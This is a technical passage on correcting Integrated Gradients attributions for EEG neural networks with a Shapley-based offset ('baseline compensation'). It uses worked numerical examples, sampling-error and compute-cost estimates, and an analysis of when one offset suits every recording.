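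The correction preserves the dummy property. If a channel has no effect on the network's output, its IG score and Shapley value are both 0, so its offset is 0 too. However, each channel has only one offset, so the correction applies to the channel's total and not to individual time points.

### An example with two channels

Suppose a network's output is $p_1 + 3p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the powers of two channels. The zero baseline is a flat line, which has no power, so IG gives channel 1 a score of $p_1$ and channel 2 a score of $3p_2$. The background data are two recordings, one with powers of 2 and 6 and the other with 6 and 4, so the average powers are 4 and 5. In this model, a channel's Shapley value is its own term minus the average of that term over the background data, which gives $p_1 - 4$ and $3(p_2 - 5)$.

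Recording A, with powers (10, 4), is the reference recording. Its IG scores are (10, 12) and its Shapley values are (6, −3), so the offset is (6 − 10, −3 − 12) = (−4, −15). The table shows the result of adding this offset to the IG scores of two other recordings.

| Recording | Powers | IG, zero baseline | Corrected scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | (10, 4) | (10, 12) | (6, −3) | (6, −3) |
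| B | (3, 7) | (3, 21) | (−1, 6) | (−1, 6) |
| C | (8, 5) | (8, 15) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |

The match is automatic for A, but it is a real result for B and C because the offset was calculated without their Shapley values.

The correction changes the sign of some scores. With a zero baseline, no score in this model can be negative, because no recording has less power than a flat line. Every channel therefore appears to be evidence for the class. Channel 1 of recording B has a power of 3, which is below the average of 4, so its corrected score is −1. Channel 2 of recording A is also below its average, and its score goes from 12 to −3.

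The correction can also change the ranking. In recording C, IG ranks channel 2 first, with an attribution of 15 compared with 8 for channel 1, although channel 2's power is exactly average. After the correction, channel 1 ranks first, with 4 compared with 0. The original ranking was wrong because channel 2 has a weight of 3 in the model, so a recording of average power gets an attribution of 15 for channel 2 and only 4 for channel 1.

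The corrected scores of B sum to 5, which is B's output (24) minus the average output over the background data (19). The original IG scores sum to B's full output (3 + 21 = 24), so they meet the stricter version of completeness in both papers on baseline compensation, but the corrected scores do not.

Completeness also provides a check on the calculation. The offsets of all channels must add up to the output at the baseline minus the average output over the background data. In this example, the offsets add up to −4 − 15 = −19, and the difference in outputs is 0 − 19 = −19. When the user estimates the Shapley values from random samples, the sum and the difference should agree to within the sampling error.

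### Shapley sampling

The reference attribution comes from an algorithm by Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. For EEG, each feature in the algorithm is a whole channel. To estimate the Shapley value of channel $i$ in recording $X$:

1. Draw a random order of the channels.
2. Draw a random recording $Y$ from the background data.
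3. Make a composite recording. Take the channels that come before $i$ in the order from $X$, and all the others, including $i$, from $Y$. Run the network on the composite.
4. Replace channel $i$ of the composite with channel $i$ of $X$, and run the network again.
5. Note the second output minus the first.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 $M$ times and average the differences.

For recording A, suppose the first draw is the order (1, 2) and the background recording with powers (2, 6). The output for the background recording is 2 + 18 = 20. Replacing channel 1 with its value from A changes the output to 10 + 18 = 28, so channel 1 contributes 8. Replacing channel 2 as well changes it to 10 + 12 = 22, so channel 2 contributes −6. For the other background recording, with powers (6, 4), the outputs are 18, 22 and 22, so the contributions are 4 and 0. The average contributions are 6 for channel 1 and −3 for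 channel 2, which are the Shapley values in the table.

The algorithm treats each channel separately and needs two runs of the network for every difference. This calculation instead went through a whole ordering of the $n$ channels, replacing one after another, so $n + 1$ runs gave one difference for each channel.

### How the error falls

Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that the estimate is correct on average and that its variance is $\sigma_i^2/M$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the single differences for channel $i$. The standard error is therefore $\sigma_i/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. In the example, the differences for channel 2 of recording A are −6 half the time and 0 the other half, so $\sigma_2 = 3$. With random draws, the standard error is 0.3 after 100 samples, 0.09 after 1,000 and 0.03 after 10,000.

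To keep the error below $e$ with a given confidence, one needs

$$M = \frac{Z^2\sigma_i^2}{e^2}$$

samples, where $Z$ is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain outputs that are probabilities, so a single difference lies between −1 and 1 and its variance is at most 1. In this worst case, an error below 0.01 takes about 65,000 samples per feature. The variances in their experiments were much lower. On small artificial datasets, about 1,000 samples per feature brought the error to a reasonably low level, and with more than 10,000 all the estimates were very close to the exact values.

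Kawai and colleagues also used 1,000 samples per channel, but they explained logits. The worst-case calculation does not apply to logits because they have no upper or lower limit, and the number of samples needed can vary widely between networks. The remedy is to calculate the variance of the differences during sampling and continue until the standard error is small compared with the gaps between the channels' scores.

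### The background data are the reference

Both papers describe baseline compensation as a method that does not require a baseline. The two-channel example shows that this is right in the sense that the choice of baseline cancels out. If the user replaces the flat line with a baseline recording that has powers of 1 and 2, the IG scores of A become (9, 6) and the offset becomes (−3, −9). IG now gives recording B scores of (2, 15), and the correction changes them to (−1, 6), the same as with the flat line.

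The corrected scores depend on the choice of background data. If the background recordings all came from seizures and had average powers of 8 and 6, the corrected scores of B would be (−5, 3). Channel 1 would then count as strong evidence against the class instead of weak evidence.

Merrick and Taly (2019) show in *The Explanation Game* that the result of many Shapley methods is an average of comparisons with single reference inputs. The scores therefore explain why the output for this input differs from the outputs for the reference inputs.

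One example is a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are male and good at lifting. For an applicant who is both, the output is 1. If 90% of the background applicants are male and half are good lifters, being male gets a score of 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. Being male scores so little because nearly all of the background applicants are male too. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature gets 0.375. Both sets of scores are exact Shapley values.

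Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew the values of absent features uniformly from all possible values. For an EEG this would mean filling channels with random noise, so the scores would explain how the recording differs from noise. Recordings from the training data are a more sensible choice. *ShaTS* (2025), a Shapley method for time series from industrial sensors, takes this approach and averages the model's predictions over a set of typical training examples. Neither paper on baseline compensation specifies its background data, although the offset depends on them.

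Composite recordings also combine electrodes from different people, or from different moments in one person's recording. This does no harm in a temporal network, which processes each channel separately and combines the channels only in a final linear layer. But a network that compares electrodes may respond to composites in ways it never does to a real EEG.

Even when the source of the background data is fixed, the particular sample can affect the ranking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They explained the same predictions of the same models five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background examples. For one loan application that a model rejected with high confidence, the three most important features in one run were all different from the three in another. The top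 features can change like this even when the two sets of scores are close, because small changes can reorder features with similar scores. Hwang and colleagues could not fully control the random choice of feature subsets, so they do not attribute all of the variation to the background data.

In baseline compensation, a new sample of background data changes the offset, which changes the scores of every corrected recording. The user should therefore keep one fixed set of background recordings, describe it along with the results, and repeat the estimate with another set to see whether the ranking stays the same.

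### The argument from paths

Kawai and colleagues use an argument about paths to justify applying one offset to all recordings. They start from Shapley's proof that only one attribution has all the desired properties. From this they infer that Shapley sampling is practically equivalent to IG with a "true baseline", an ideal but unknown reference input. On this view, the reference attribution is an integral of gradients along a path from the true baseline to the reference recording.

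Subtracting the IG scores is equivalent to following the IG path backwards, from the reference recording to the zero input. The offset therefore belongs to a path that starts at the true baseline, passes through the reference recording and ends at zero. A referee of the 2022 paper asked Kawai and colleagues to justify the next step, in which the recording drops out. They answered that the integral of the gradients has the same value along any path, so going through the recording gives the same result as going directly from the true baseline to zero. The offset then depends only on the two baselines and must be the same for every recording.

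Adding the estimated offset to a new recording's IG scores corrects them. The corrected scores are attributions along a path that runs from the true baseline to zero and then to the recording.

The two-channel example fits this account. A recording with powers of 4 and 5 is a true baseline, because IG from it to recording A gives (6, −3), which matches the Shapley values. From this baseline to the flat line, the power in channel 1 falls from 4 to 0 and the power in channel 2 falls from 5 to 0, so IG gives (−4, −15), which is the offset. The argument can fail for other networks, because each channel's share can depend on the path, even though the total over all channels does not.

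### Computing costs

Kawai and colleagues measure the amount of computation by the number of times the network has to run, forwards or backwards. Their example is a dataset with 61 electrodes and 200 recordings to explain.

- IG takes 200 steps per recording, which makes 200 × 200 = 40,000.
- Shapley sampling takes 1,000 samples for each of the 61 electrodes, or 61,000 runs per recording. For 200 recordings this makes 12,200,000.
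- Compensated IG takes 610,000 runs for the Shapley values of ten reference recordings, plus the 40,000 for IG. The total is 650,000, about 95% less than for Shapley sampling.

The cost of the reference attribution does not grow with the number of recordings, so the saving does.

| Recordings to explain | IG | Compensated IG | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40,000 | 650,000 | 12,200,000 |
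| 1,000 | 200,000 | 810,000 | 61,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,610,000 | 610,000,000 |

The row for 1,000 recordings corresponds to the ratio of 20:81:6100 that Tachikawa and colleagues report, a saving of almost 99%. Compensated IG takes 1.3 times as much computation as IG for 10,000 recordings, four times as much for 1,000 and 16 times as much for 200. Kawai and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods take almost the same amount of computation therefore holds for 10,000 recordings, but not for 1,000 or 200.

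With ten recordings or fewer to explain, applying Shapley sampling to them directly takes less computation, because compensation itself requires Shapley sampling on ten recordings. A hospital that explains every new EEG from the same network would gain the most from compensation, since once it has the offset, each additional recording takes 200 gradient steps instead of 61,000 runs.

The count is simplified in three ways. It leaves out the IG scores of the ten reference recordings, which take another 2,000 steps. It also assumes that a gradient step takes as much compute as a forward run, although computing a gradient requires both a forward and a backward pass. If a step takes three times as much compute as a forward run, the total for compensated IG rises to about 736,000, which is still 94% less than for Shapley sampling. Finally, the count assumes one run per sample, which is only enough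 with the shortcut of going through a whole order. The original algorithm needs two, which doubles the runs for Shapley sampling in both methods and hardly affects the ratio.

Full Shapley sampling can be slow even with few features. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 credit decisions with ten features took about 24 hours on a modern graphics processor. They used up to 1,024 feature subsets per decision and 100 background examples.

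### Ten reference recordings instead of one

If the argument from paths is correct, every recording has the same offset, so one reference recording is enough. Kawai and colleagues say this too, but they used ten, in addition to the recordings they wanted to explain, to reduce the sampling error.

Sampling error does more damage in an offset than in an ordinary Shapley estimate, because the user adds the same error to every recording's scores. In the two-channel example, an offset from 1,000 samples has a standard error of 0.09 for channel 2. If the offset is 0.09 too high, the channel's score is 0.09 too high in all 200 recordings, and so is the average. Applying Shapley sampling to each recording separately would produce independent errors that largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.007 in the average. This matters for the published results because Kawai and colleagues average the scores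 over 100 or 200 recordings before drawing scalp maps.

Ten reference recordings with 1,000 samples each per channel reduce the standard error of the offset to 0.03. In this example, one reference recording with 10,000 samples per channel would do the same, because the differences vary only with the background recording drawn. Sampling error alone is therefore no reason to use more reference recordings.

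The better reason for using several recordings is to compare their offsets. With 1,000 samples per recording, the ten offsets for channel 2 should differ by about 0.09. If they differ by 2 or 3, the offset depends on the recording, and no single value can correct every recording. The average of ten such offsets is about right for a typical recording but can be far off for an unusual one. Neither paper reports how much its ten offsets varied.

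### Cheaper estimates of the Shapley value

Shapley sampling accounts for 94% of the computation in compensated IG with 200 recordings. Methods from 2025 and 2026 reach the same accuracy with fewer evaluations and could replace it in step 3.

The simplest change is to pair each random order with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, prove that a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. As with $x_1^2x_2$, the feature that comes second gets all the credit for a joint effect, so averaging over an order and its reverse splits the credit equally. If the channels do not interact, one order is enough.

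Mayer and Wüthrich tested this on a function of five features, in which the first two interact only with each other and the other three interact in a more complicated way. One order and its reverse gave the exact values for the first two features, −0.8153 and −0.1830. The values for the other three were wrong (for example, 1.4810 instead of 0.5998), but their sum was correct.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain more generally why such pairs help. They prove that the Shapley value depends only on the differences between the output with a set of features present and the output with exactly the remaining features present. With two features, this is easy to see from the formula for the first one:

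$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

Each bracket compares a set with its complement. Evaluating sets in these pairs removes the part of the function that has no effect on the result but would add noise to the estimate.

Other methods use a regression instead of averaging differences. They evaluate the network with random sets of features present, fit a simpler function to the outputs and calculate that function's Shapley values exactly. Each evaluation then contributes to the estimates for all features. The simpler function will not fit perfectly, so Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, add a correction estimated from the remaining error. On eight datasets, the error of their method, Regression MSR, was up to 11 times lower than that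 of Permutation SHAP, the most popular method based on random orders. Baseline compensation similarly corrects a quick approximation, IG, but it uses the same correction for all recordings, whereas Regression MSR estimates a new one for each input.

Fumagalli and colleagues combine the two ideas in OddSHAP, which fits only the part of the function that affects the Shapley value. Their benchmark includes two datasets with 60 features, close to the 61 electrodes in the EEG example. Each method could evaluate 5,521 sets of features. The table gives the mean squared errors in millionths. Leverage SHAP is an earlier regression method that fits a linear function.

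| Method | First dataset (IL60) | Second dataset (CG60) |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 130 | 140 |
| Leverage SHAP | 26 | 25 |
| Regression MSR | 9.7 | 76 |
| OddSHAP | 1.6 | 6.2 |

OddSHAP's error is 81 times lower than that of random orders on the first dataset and 23 times lower on the second. The squared error of random orders is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so they would need about 81 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP on the first dataset and about 23 times as many on the second.

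*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that the errors of many such estimators have the same main term, which depends on how one draws the sets and how well the simpler function predicts the output. The paper's method, EASE, uses a first batch of evaluations to choose the way of drawing sets and the simpler function that make this term as small as possible. *ShaplEIG* (2026) uses the results so far to select each new set. It is intended for cases where a single evaluation takes a great deal of computation, for example because it involves retraining a model, and not for cases like running a small EEG network.

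These savings apply only partly to EEG. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm draws one background recording per sample. The newer methods treat the output for a set of features as exact, so with background data they must average over all the background recordings. With 100 recordings, 5,521 sets require 552,100 runs of the network, nine times as many as the 61,000 that Kawai and colleagues used for each reference recording. Ten recordings would require about as many runs as theirs, but a background that small may not be representative.

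Temporal networks allow a much simpler solution. The final layer of such a network adds up one term per channel, plus a constant, and anyone with access to the network can read these terms after a single run. A channel's exact Shapley value is its term for the recording minus the average of that term over the background data, as in the two-channel example. With 1,000 background recordings, explaining 200 recordings takes 1,200 runs, compared with 40,000 for IG alone and 650,000 for compensated IG. So for the networks that Kawai and colleagues' full claim covers, the user can get exact channel scores with fewer runs than IG needs and no offset to estimate. Compensation saves computation only for networks that mix channels before the final layer, and Kawai and colleagues do not claim that it is fully reliable for those.

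## When one offset is valid for every recording

One offset corrects every recording exactly if the network is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single channel. The temporal networks that Kawai and colleagues tested are additive. If channels interact, the offset usually changes from one recording to the next, and the argument from paths does not rule this out.

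### The exact case

The output of an additive model has the form

$$F(X) = c + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the whole time series of channel $i$, $h_i$ is the term that the network computes from it, and $c$ is a constant. The terms can be highly nonlinear, and each channel can have a different one.

With a baseline $X'$, the IG score of channel $i$, summed over time, is

$$A_i(X) = \int_0^1 \sum_t (x_{i,t} - x'_{i,t})\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_{i,t}}\, d\alpha = h_i(x_i) - h_i(x'_i)$$

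By the chain rule, the sum inside the integral is the rate at which $h_i$ changes along the line from baseline to recording. Integrating this rate gives the total change in $h_i$, which no other channel affects.

For the Shapley value, consider one step of Shapley sampling. Replacing channel $i$ of a composite recording, which comes from the background recording $Y$, with channel $i$ of $X$ changes the output by $h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)$. The change is the same whatever the other channels contain, so the order of replacement has no effect. Averaging over the background recordings gives

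$$\phi_i(X) = h_i(x_i) - \bar h_i$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average of $h_i$ over the background data. Subtracting the IG score gives the offset:

$$D_i = \phi_i(X) - A_i(X) = h_i(x'_i) - \bar h_i$$

The recording's own term, $h_i(x_i)$, cancels out, leaving the channel's term at the baseline minus its average over the background data. This difference is the same for every recording. In the two-channel power example, channel 2's term is 0 at the flat line and 15 on average, so its offset is −15.

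In an additive model, the channel-by-channel test of the zero baseline also measures the offset, because the difference between the test's two average outputs is $h_i(0) - \bar h_i$.

The derivation requires absent channels to be filled in without regard to the channels already present, as Shapley sampling does. The result can fail under the conditional rule, which fills them with values that are likely given the present ones. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* has an example with the function $y^2$, which ignores a second feature $x$. For an input with rare values of both features, the conditional rule divides the credit equally between them, because knowing $x$ is enough to infer $y$. The ignored feature then has a Shapley value of 11.25 and an IG score of 0. The gap between the two scores is different for other inputs.

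A model can also be additive over groups of channels. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) shows that if a function is a sum $g(x_A) + h(x_B)$ over two sets of features, the quantity that the Shapley value divides is also a sum, with one part for each set, provided the features are independent or the absent ones are sampled independently of the present ones. Suppose a network combines the electrodes over the left half of the head, separately combines those over the right, and adds the two results. Each half then has a constant offset, although a single electrode may not. The explanation is coarser, though, because it gives one score per half instead of one per electrode.

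### An independent example

In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) derived constant offsets for a model unrelated to EEG, the function $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. From any baseline, IG gives each feature its own term minus that term's value at the baseline. Hentschel's companion paper, *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (2026), gives the Shapley values for the same function, which are each feature's term minus that term's average over the background.

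The two terms are 1 and 0 at the zero input and average 2 and 0 over the distribution, so the offset for a zero baseline is (−1, 0) for every input. The zero baseline needs this correction even though zero is the average input here, because squaring makes the average output (2) higher than the output at the average input (1).

Hentschel compared three choices of reference on a million inputs. The table gives the average IG scores.

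| Reference | Average score of x₁ | Average score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The zero input | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Inputs from the whole distribution | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Inputs whose output is close to the average, 2 | 0.44 | −0.44 |

Changing the baseline from the zero input to the whole distribution adds (−1, 0) to every input's scores, and changing it to the near-average inputs adds (−0.56, −0.44). Both pairs sum to −1, the output at zero minus the average output, but they split it differently between the two features. Hentschel attributes the constant differences to the additive structure and notes that in general nonlinear models they depend on the input being explained. This example checks the algebra of a two-feature formula, so it cannot show how close a trained network comes to the exact case.

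The companion paper also shows how much a small background sample can shift the offset. The average Shapley scores were −0.15 and 0.04 with 100 randomly drawn inputs as the background, and 1.07 and 0.00 with only the zero input. The offset from this sample is therefore about (−1.22, 0.04) instead of (−1, 0). An error of this size is normal, because the first term has a variance of 6 and so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.24. Using this sample would make the first feature's score 0.22 too low for every input.

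### The error in the argument from paths

The path argument reaches the same conclusion as the derivation but does not assume an additive model. In 2018, Tachikawa and colleagues simply stated that the integral from the true baseline to zero depends only on those two points. Kawai and colleagues later explained to their referee that this is because the integral is the same along any path.

The total over all channels is the same for every path, but each channel's share can depend on the path. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), the share of $x_1$ was 0, 8 or 12, depending on the path. Baseline compensation works channel by channel, so it needs each share to be the same for every path, which is guaranteed only if the model is additive.

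We can calculate the error for a version of the power example with an interaction, where the output is $p_1 + 3p_2 + 0.1\,p_1p_2$. The baseline is still a flat line, and the background data now consist of one recording with powers (4, 5).

As the signals grow from the flat line to the recording, both powers increase in proportion, so IG splits the interaction equally. Recording A has powers (10, 4) and an interaction of 4. Its IG scores are 10 + 2 = 12 and 12 + 2 = 14.

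Each channel's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders of replacement. The background recording has an output of 21. Replacing channel 1 with its value from A raises the output to 30, and replacing channel 2 then lowers it to 26, so the contributions are 9 and −4. In the opposite order, channel 2 lowers the output to 17.6 and channel 1 raises it to 26, so channel 1 contributes 8.4 and channel 2 contributes −3.4. The Shapley values are therefore 8.7 for channel 1 and −3.7 for channel 2. The table gives these results and those for recording B, which has powers (3, 7).

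| | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| IG, flat-line baseline | (12, 14) | (4.05, 22.05) |
| Shapley values | (8.7, −3.7) | (−1.6, 6.7) |
| Offset | (−3.3, −17.7) | (−5.65, −15.35) |
| Sum of the offset | −21 | −21 |
| Scores corrected with A's offset | (8.7, −3.7) | (0.75, 4.35) |

The two offsets have the same sum but different parts. If A is the reference recording, channel 1 of B gets a score of 0.75 instead of the correct −1.6, so weak evidence against the class appears as weak evidence for it. B's corrected scores still sum to the correct total of 5.1, so the completeness check on the offset cannot detect the error.

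In this example, the argument fails only at the step that drops A or B from the path. If the two powers are the input features, the recording with powers (4, 5) is a true baseline, because IG from it gives the Shapley values of both A and B. The path from this baseline straight to the flat line gives (−5, −16), but the path through A gives (−3.3, −17.7) and the path through B gives (−5.65, −15.35).

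When the powers are plotted on two axes, the true baseline, recording A and the flat line form a triangle with an area of 17. Multiplying this area by the strength of the interaction, 0.1, gives 1.7, which is exactly how much channel 1's share changes when the route goes through A. For B the area is 6.5 and the change is 0.65, in the opposite direction because B lies on the other side of the direct route. By Green's theorem, the change is in general the integral of the mixed second derivative over the enclosed area. This derivative measures how much the slope for one feature depends on the other. In an additive model it is 0 everywhere, so the detour has no effect.

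For any recording in this example, the offset of channel 1 is

$$D_1 = -5 + \frac{p_1}{4} - \frac{p_2}{5}$$

and channel 2's offset is $-21 - D_1$. If both powers double from (4, 5) to (8, 10), the offset stays at (−5, −16). It changes when one channel gains power relative to the other. A seizure that begins in one temporal lobe does just that, so an offset from an ordinary recording could be most wrong in the recordings that a neurologist most wants to explain.

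In an additive model, by contrast, the path argument gives the right answer. If the terms are continuous, a true baseline also exists, because each channel has a signal at which its term equals the background average, and these signals together form the baseline. There may be more than one true baseline. In Hentschel's regression, both (−0.41, 0) and (2.41, 0) are true baselines for the whole distribution.

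### When IG and Shapley values coincide

A model can have a constant offset without being additive. For the product $x_1x_2$, with zero as both the baseline and the only background recording, IG and the Shapley value both assign half of the product to each feature, so the offset is 0 for every input.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows how IG is related to the Shapley value. Suppose each feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value in $m$ equal steps, and the Shapley calculation treats every step as a separate player. With $m = 1$ this is the ordinary Shapley value. As $m$ grows, the paths traced by random orders of steps approach the straight line from baseline to input, and the result approaches IG. For $x_1^2x_2$ at (2, 3), the score of $x_1$ is $8 - 2/m$, which is 6 with one step, 7 with two, and 7.8 with ten, and approaches IG's 8. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature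 Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (2026) uses this connection to define a family of attribution methods with an adjustable step size, ranging from the single-baseline Shapley value to IG. In an additive model the number of steps makes no difference, because the effect of each step does not depend on the other features.

Feng and colleagues prove that the two methods also agree on products of any number of different features, such as $x_1x_2x_3$, and on sums of such products and single-feature terms. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, extend this to a wider class. They measure each feature's progress from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The methods agree on a product if every feature contributes the same function of its progress, because the features are then interchangeable and both methods must give them equal shares. The product of two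 powers belongs to this class when the baseline is a flat line, since both powers grow with the square of $\alpha$.

Hama and colleagues call these interactions "still quite special", and a small change in the input can take a function out of the class. For $e^{x_1 + x_2}$ with a reference of (0, 0), IG and Shapley values agree at (1, 1). At (1, 2), IG gives 6.36 and 12.72, while the Shapley values are 7.21 and 11.88. The offset, computed from unrounded scores, is (0, 0) at (1, 1) and (0.85, −0.85) at (1, 2).

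*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that, with a zero baseline, IG divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally, so the methods disagree when the exponents differ. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at (2, 2), IG gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 and the Shapley value gives it 1/2. The paper describes IG's answer as much more equitable. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* also favors IG, though less strongly, for $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1). IG gives 180 and 36, in the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, and the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

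In the last example, the offset is (−10, 10) even though both methods use the same reference, so a flaw in the baseline cannot explain it. If channels interact, an offset can therefore include both the effect of changing the reference and the difference between how IG and Shapley divide an interaction. Adding the offset moves the scores towards Shapley's rule, which is an improvement only for someone who prefers that rule.

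The offset can also be constant when the model has an interaction and the background inputs vary. For $x_1x_2$ with a zero baseline, if both features average 0 over the background data, each feature's offset is minus half the average of $y_1y_2$ over the background. With the two background inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the offset is (−0.5, −0.5) for every input.

The same holds if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two EEG channels and the model sums their products over all time points, provided the background recordings average 0 at every time point. This sum is a covariance, a simple measure of how closely two brain areas work together, so a model based entirely on a relation between channels can have a constant offset. The offset is no longer constant if the background averages are not 0, or if a later layer transforms the covariance with almost any nonlinear function.

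### What Theorem 1 proves

The theoretical support for baseline compensation in the 2022 paper is a theorem about networks of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_i \sum_j W_{ij}\, g_j(x_i)$$

Here $g_j$ is the $j$-th output of the temporal layers, which apply the same filters to every channel, and $W_{ij}$ is the final layer's weight on this output for channel $i$. Kawai and colleagues require the network to process the channels independently and identically. By Theorem 1, every path method then has the symmetry property, so two channels that play the same role get equal scores.

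The proof first uses linearity to calculate the score of channel $p$ from its own terms alone, $\sum_j W_{pj}\,g_j(x_p)$. The paper then argues that symmetric channels $p$ and $q$ have equal weights and equal filter outputs, so their scores are equal.

The second step relies on an assumption the paper does not state. If swapping two channels never changes the output, they contribute through the same function, up to a constant. But their filter outputs are equal only if their signals are also equal, or at least have the same effect on the filters. For example, swapping the channels never changes the output of a model that computes $p_1 + p_2$, yet the channels should not get equal scores for a recording with powers (10, 4). Sundararajan and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring equal inputs and equal baselines.

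The theorem is about symmetry, and its proof does not establish whether the offset is the same for every recording. As the derivation for additive models shows, the offset is constant if the network processes each channel independently, even if it doesn't process them all identically. For example, the sleep dataset that Kawai and colleagues used has two EEG channels and one eye-movement channel. A network could use separate filters for the eye channel, which would seem sensible because the signals are so different, and one offset would still correct every recording exactly.

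Meeting both constraints does not guarantee symmetry after the correction either. For the output $p_1 + p_2$ again, with average background powers of 4 and 5, a recording with powers (6, 6) has IG scores of (6, 6) with a flat-line baseline, but its corrected scores are (2, 1). *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the general condition that the background distribution must also be symmetric in the two features. In one of its examples, the output is the sum of two features that are each either 1 or 2. If they take the value 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their scores for the input (2, 2) are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$.

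Unequal scores make sense here. If an electrode at the back of the head usually records a stronger alpha rhythm than one at the front, the same strong rhythm is more unusual at the front, and a comparison with typical recordings should reflect this. But unequal scores contradict the paper's claim that the method gives equal contributions to two electrodes with the same role in the classification.

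The confusion between the two properties also affects how Kawai and colleagues interpret their results. Agreement with Shapley sampling is weaker in networks that mix channels, which they attribute to a violation of symmetry. The more direct explanation is that interactions make the offset depend on the recording, so an offset estimated on ten recordings is partly wrong for the others.

### What makes a network non-additive

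The most common source of interactions in EEG networks is a spatial filter, which computes a weighted sum of several electrodes, followed by a nonlinear step. The sum is additive, but the nonlinear step makes the effect of one electrode depend on the others. Squaring $x_1 + x_2$, for example, produces the joint term $2x_1x_2$. In the spatiotemporal networks of Kawai and colleagues, the second layer combines electrodes and then keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring values in time. A change in one electrode may have no effect until another electrode makes their combined value the larger of the two.

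Attention layers that operate across channels have the same effect. They weight each channel by its relevance relative to the others. The weights usually sum to 1, so a strong signal in one channel reduces the influence of the rest.

The effect of re-referencing depends on where it takes place. If the model subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one, every electrode affects the input to every channel's filters, so the output is no longer a sum of single-electrode terms. If the user subtracts the average beforehand and treats the re-referenced signals as the channels, the model can still be additive. The scores then refer to each electrode's voltage relative to the scalp average, not to its original signal. The same applies to scaling all channels by their common amplitude.

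Even an additive network loses this property if the user explains a probability instead of a logit. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the difference between their logits is a sum of channel terms. A channel that adds 2 to a difference of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. If the other channels have already brought the difference to 2, the same channel raises the probability only from 0.88 to 0.98. Kawai and colleagues say IG is usually applied before softmax, which converts logits into probabilities. Hentschel recommends logits because softmax saturates and makes the classes depend on each other. The difference between two logits is also safe to explain, since it is a sum of channel terms whenever both logits are.

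Scores for single time points can fail even in a purely temporal network. Such a network keeps the channels separate, but its filters combine time points within each channel. In the sleep network, the first layer's filters span 50 samples, or half a second, and the layer then keeps the largest of every five neighbouring values. Time points therefore interact, and the offset of a single time point can change with the recording. Kawai and colleagues write that their method reliably computed the contributions of data points over the time series in this dataset. The additive structure doesn't support this for individual time points, because it guarantees a constant offset only for the sum over each channel.

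Other common components do not invalidate the single offset. Temporal filtering, pooling within a channel and nonlinear functions of a single channel all become part of $h_i$. Batch normalisation, which Kawai and colleagues use in every layer except the last, is a fixed rescaling after training, but only if the user switches the network to evaluation mode. In training mode, the layer rescales each recording according to the others in its batch.

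A network that can mix channels may learn to mix them very little. Feng and colleagues generated 10,000 noisy samples from an additive function of five features and trained ordinary networks on them, without constraining the networks to keep the features separate. They then compared IG with the Shapley value for 100 inputs, using the midpoint of the features' range as the reference for both. The two would be identical for the true function, but they differed somewhat for the fitted networks, by amounts that Feng and colleagues describe as not substantial. An additive pattern in the data therefore doesn't make the network exactly additive, but it can make a single offset a good approximation. How good depends on the network, so the user has to measure it.

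### Reading the scores from the final layer

The shortcut for temporal networks, which reads each channel's exact score from the final layer, has this formula:

$$A_i^c(X) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,g_j(x_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_j W_{ij}\,g_j\big(y_i^{(b)}\big)$$

where $y_i^{(b)}$ is channel $i$ of the $b$-th of $B$ background recordings. There is no baseline in this formula and no gradient to integrate.

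This takes little work in the temporal network that Kawai and colleagues trained on the alcoholism dataset. The network's last temporal layer has ten filters and averages each filter's output over the whole recording, so each of the 61 electrodes supplies ten numbers to the final layer. The final layer computes the score for a class by multiplying these 610 numbers by 610 weights and adding the products and a constant. An electrode's term is the sum of its ten products. The user saves the 610 numbers during an ordinary run, computes the 61 terms, and subtracts from each term its average over the background recordings. The constant is the same for every recording, so it cancels.

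These scores are exact for the chosen background data, whereas compensated IG has errors from random sampling and from approximating the integral. The shortcut is therefore a good test of baseline compensation software on a temporal network. If the two sets of scores differ by more than these errors, the code has a bug or the network is still in training mode.

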